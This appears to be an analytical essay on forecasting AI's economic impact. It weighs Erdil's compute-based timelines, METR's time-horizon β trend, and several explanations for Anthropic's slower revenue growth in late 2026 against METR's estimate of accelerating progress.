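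However, a company can spend $100,000 on AI without reorganising its business around it, since that is about what it might pay one skilled employee. Only around 250 customers spent $10 million or more. These figures show that many companies now buy AI, but we can't tell from them how long a company would take to hand over most of its work.

A pause in new model releases would be a good test, because any further revenue growth would have to come mostly from wider use of existing models. So far, developers have released models too often for anyone to separate the effect of wider use from the effect of new models.

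Adoption also depends on hardware. Erdil expects AI's work to become more economically important than human work roughly when AI chips have ten times the computing power of all human brains. He puts that level at 10^26 operations a second, and calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on computing could buy that much computing power. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data centre chips worldwide could perform only about 4 × 10^21 operations a second.

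Erdil's argument implies a wait of decades only if growth slows. At 2.3x growth a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the world's stock of AI chips, Nvidia's chips would match human brains about nine years after the end of 2024 and reach Erdil's level after about twelve.

If AI can do a job but businesses haven't adopted it, revenue per chip can help show why. It rises when chips are scarce, because customers bid up their price, and falls when businesses are slow to change, because AI companies have chips to spare. Erdil wrote in 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if revenue per chip fell by the end of the decade. But Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing has risen sharply since then, despite a dip in the latest quarter, which suggests that slow customers haven't been its main problem.

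### Whether present methods lack a needed ability

Erdil's doubts about present methods come from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do best at things people find hard and struggle with things people find easy. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks like those done by OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He therefore expects AI's cost advantage to shrink on harder work.

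Lifland said on AXRP that when they began work on *AI 2027* in 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, the skill of making progress over many steps. This skill includes noticing mistakes, breaking down a problem and changing approach when something isn't working. Kokotajlo thought developers hadn't yet done much training aimed at it, so a few more orders of magnitude might be enough to produce it.

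Lifland suggests checking whether AI's success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer, as it should if AI is learning this general skill. In METR's formula for the time horizon, that would mean a lower β. Lifland said in an AXRP interview that this might not be happening yet. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks imply that β fell from about 1.0 in March 2026 to about 0.66 in October, which is the change he predicted.

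But the curve can also flatten because agents keep failing at short tasks. OpenAI's 80% horizon barely moved, so its agents may have learned to persist without becoming reliable. The estimate of β also comes from the same figures as the horizons, so it is just as rough. The data are consistent with both a general skill that AI is gradually learning and a lack of reliability that more training of the same kind won't fix.

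Revenue could eventually reveal that AI lacks an important ability. Once AI had taken over all the work it could do without that ability, revenue would level off, while scores on tests that a computer can check might keep rising. Several years of flat revenue and rising scores would therefore be strong evidence that present methods lack something important.

### Autumn 2026 as a test case

In early November 2026, Anthropic's revenue and capability data seemed to diverge. The company reported that its quarterly revenue growth had fallen from 2.4x to 1.5x, and three days later METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus, quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

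If revenue depended only on capability, as in the AI Futures Project's formula, doubling the pace of progress would square the yearly growth factor. Growth of 5x a year, or 1.5x a quarter, would become 25x a year, or 2.2x a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew at close to the faster rate in the first two quarters of 2026 and at the slower rate in the third.

There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

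| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Limited supply | Growth picks up when more chips arrive |
| Ordinary slowing | Growth stays low despite better models and more chips |
| Removed customers | Growth hardly slowed once their spending is left out |
| Adoption lag | Growth picks up after customers get the newest models |
| Overstated research gains | The newest models disappoint on real work, or progress falls back to its old pace |

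**Limited supply.** Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests that the computing power Anthropic has bought would probably limit its growth at some point. The company's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter are a sign that it was already short of computing power. But it doesn't seem to have taken many chips away from customers to speed up research. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports a gross margin of 85% for the quarter. Serving customers therefore accounted for at most about 26% of computing costs, almost the same as in the first half of the year.

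**Ordinary slowing.** OpenAI's revenue also grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, so Anthropic's slowdown doesn't mean it lost much ground to its main rival. Jung In Yun of Fibonacci Asset Management told Business Standard that competition could push prices down further, in which case revenue might grow more slowly than usage. Anthropic's run rate then rose 14% in October, the first full month after the release of Opus 5.5. At that pace, revenue would again grow 1.5x in a quarter. One month is weak evidence, but the new model hasn't yet brought growth back to its spring rate.

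**Removed customers.** The loss of customers who violated Anthropic's policies could explain more of the slowdown in its revenue growth than it first appears to. In the most extreme case, these customers supplied 7% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and spent all of it in the second quarter. Revenue from everyone else would then have grown 1.95x in the second quarter and 1.84x in the third, so most of the slowdown would disappear. Anthropic didn't cut these customers off until August, so some of their spending probably came later and the true effect was smaller. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the amended prospectus gave no further detail on how much revenue came from developers training their own systems on Claude's output. Quarterly figures for the removed customers would show how much of the slowdown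 they explain.

**Adoption lag.** Some of the progress METR measured hadn't reached customers. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. These models couldn't have earned customer revenue in the third quarter. But the speedup was already 1.7x without the newest models, so most of the measured acceleration didn't depend on them. Customers may still have needed time to find uses for the released models.

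**Overstated research gains.** METR's estimate could also be too high. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for Anthropic's earlier jump in capability with Mythos. Anthropic had been behind other developers on the Epoch Capabilities Index and might have caught up. Or it might have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount, which would have brought forward progress that it couldn't keep repeating. METR has since dismissed faster growth in training computation as the cause, but catching up would be consistent with METR's lower figure of 1.4x for all developers.

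The slowdown is therefore weak evidence against METR's estimate. One quarter of revenue can't show whether research has sped up, especially when removed customers may account for much of the change. The next few quarters should be more informative. If Anthropic releases its newest models, has enough chips to serve them and still grows only 1.5x a quarter, limited supply and delayed releases will no longer be good explanations for the slowdown. Independent tests on real work could then help show whether the models had improved less than METR thought or customers had become slower to pay for better ones.
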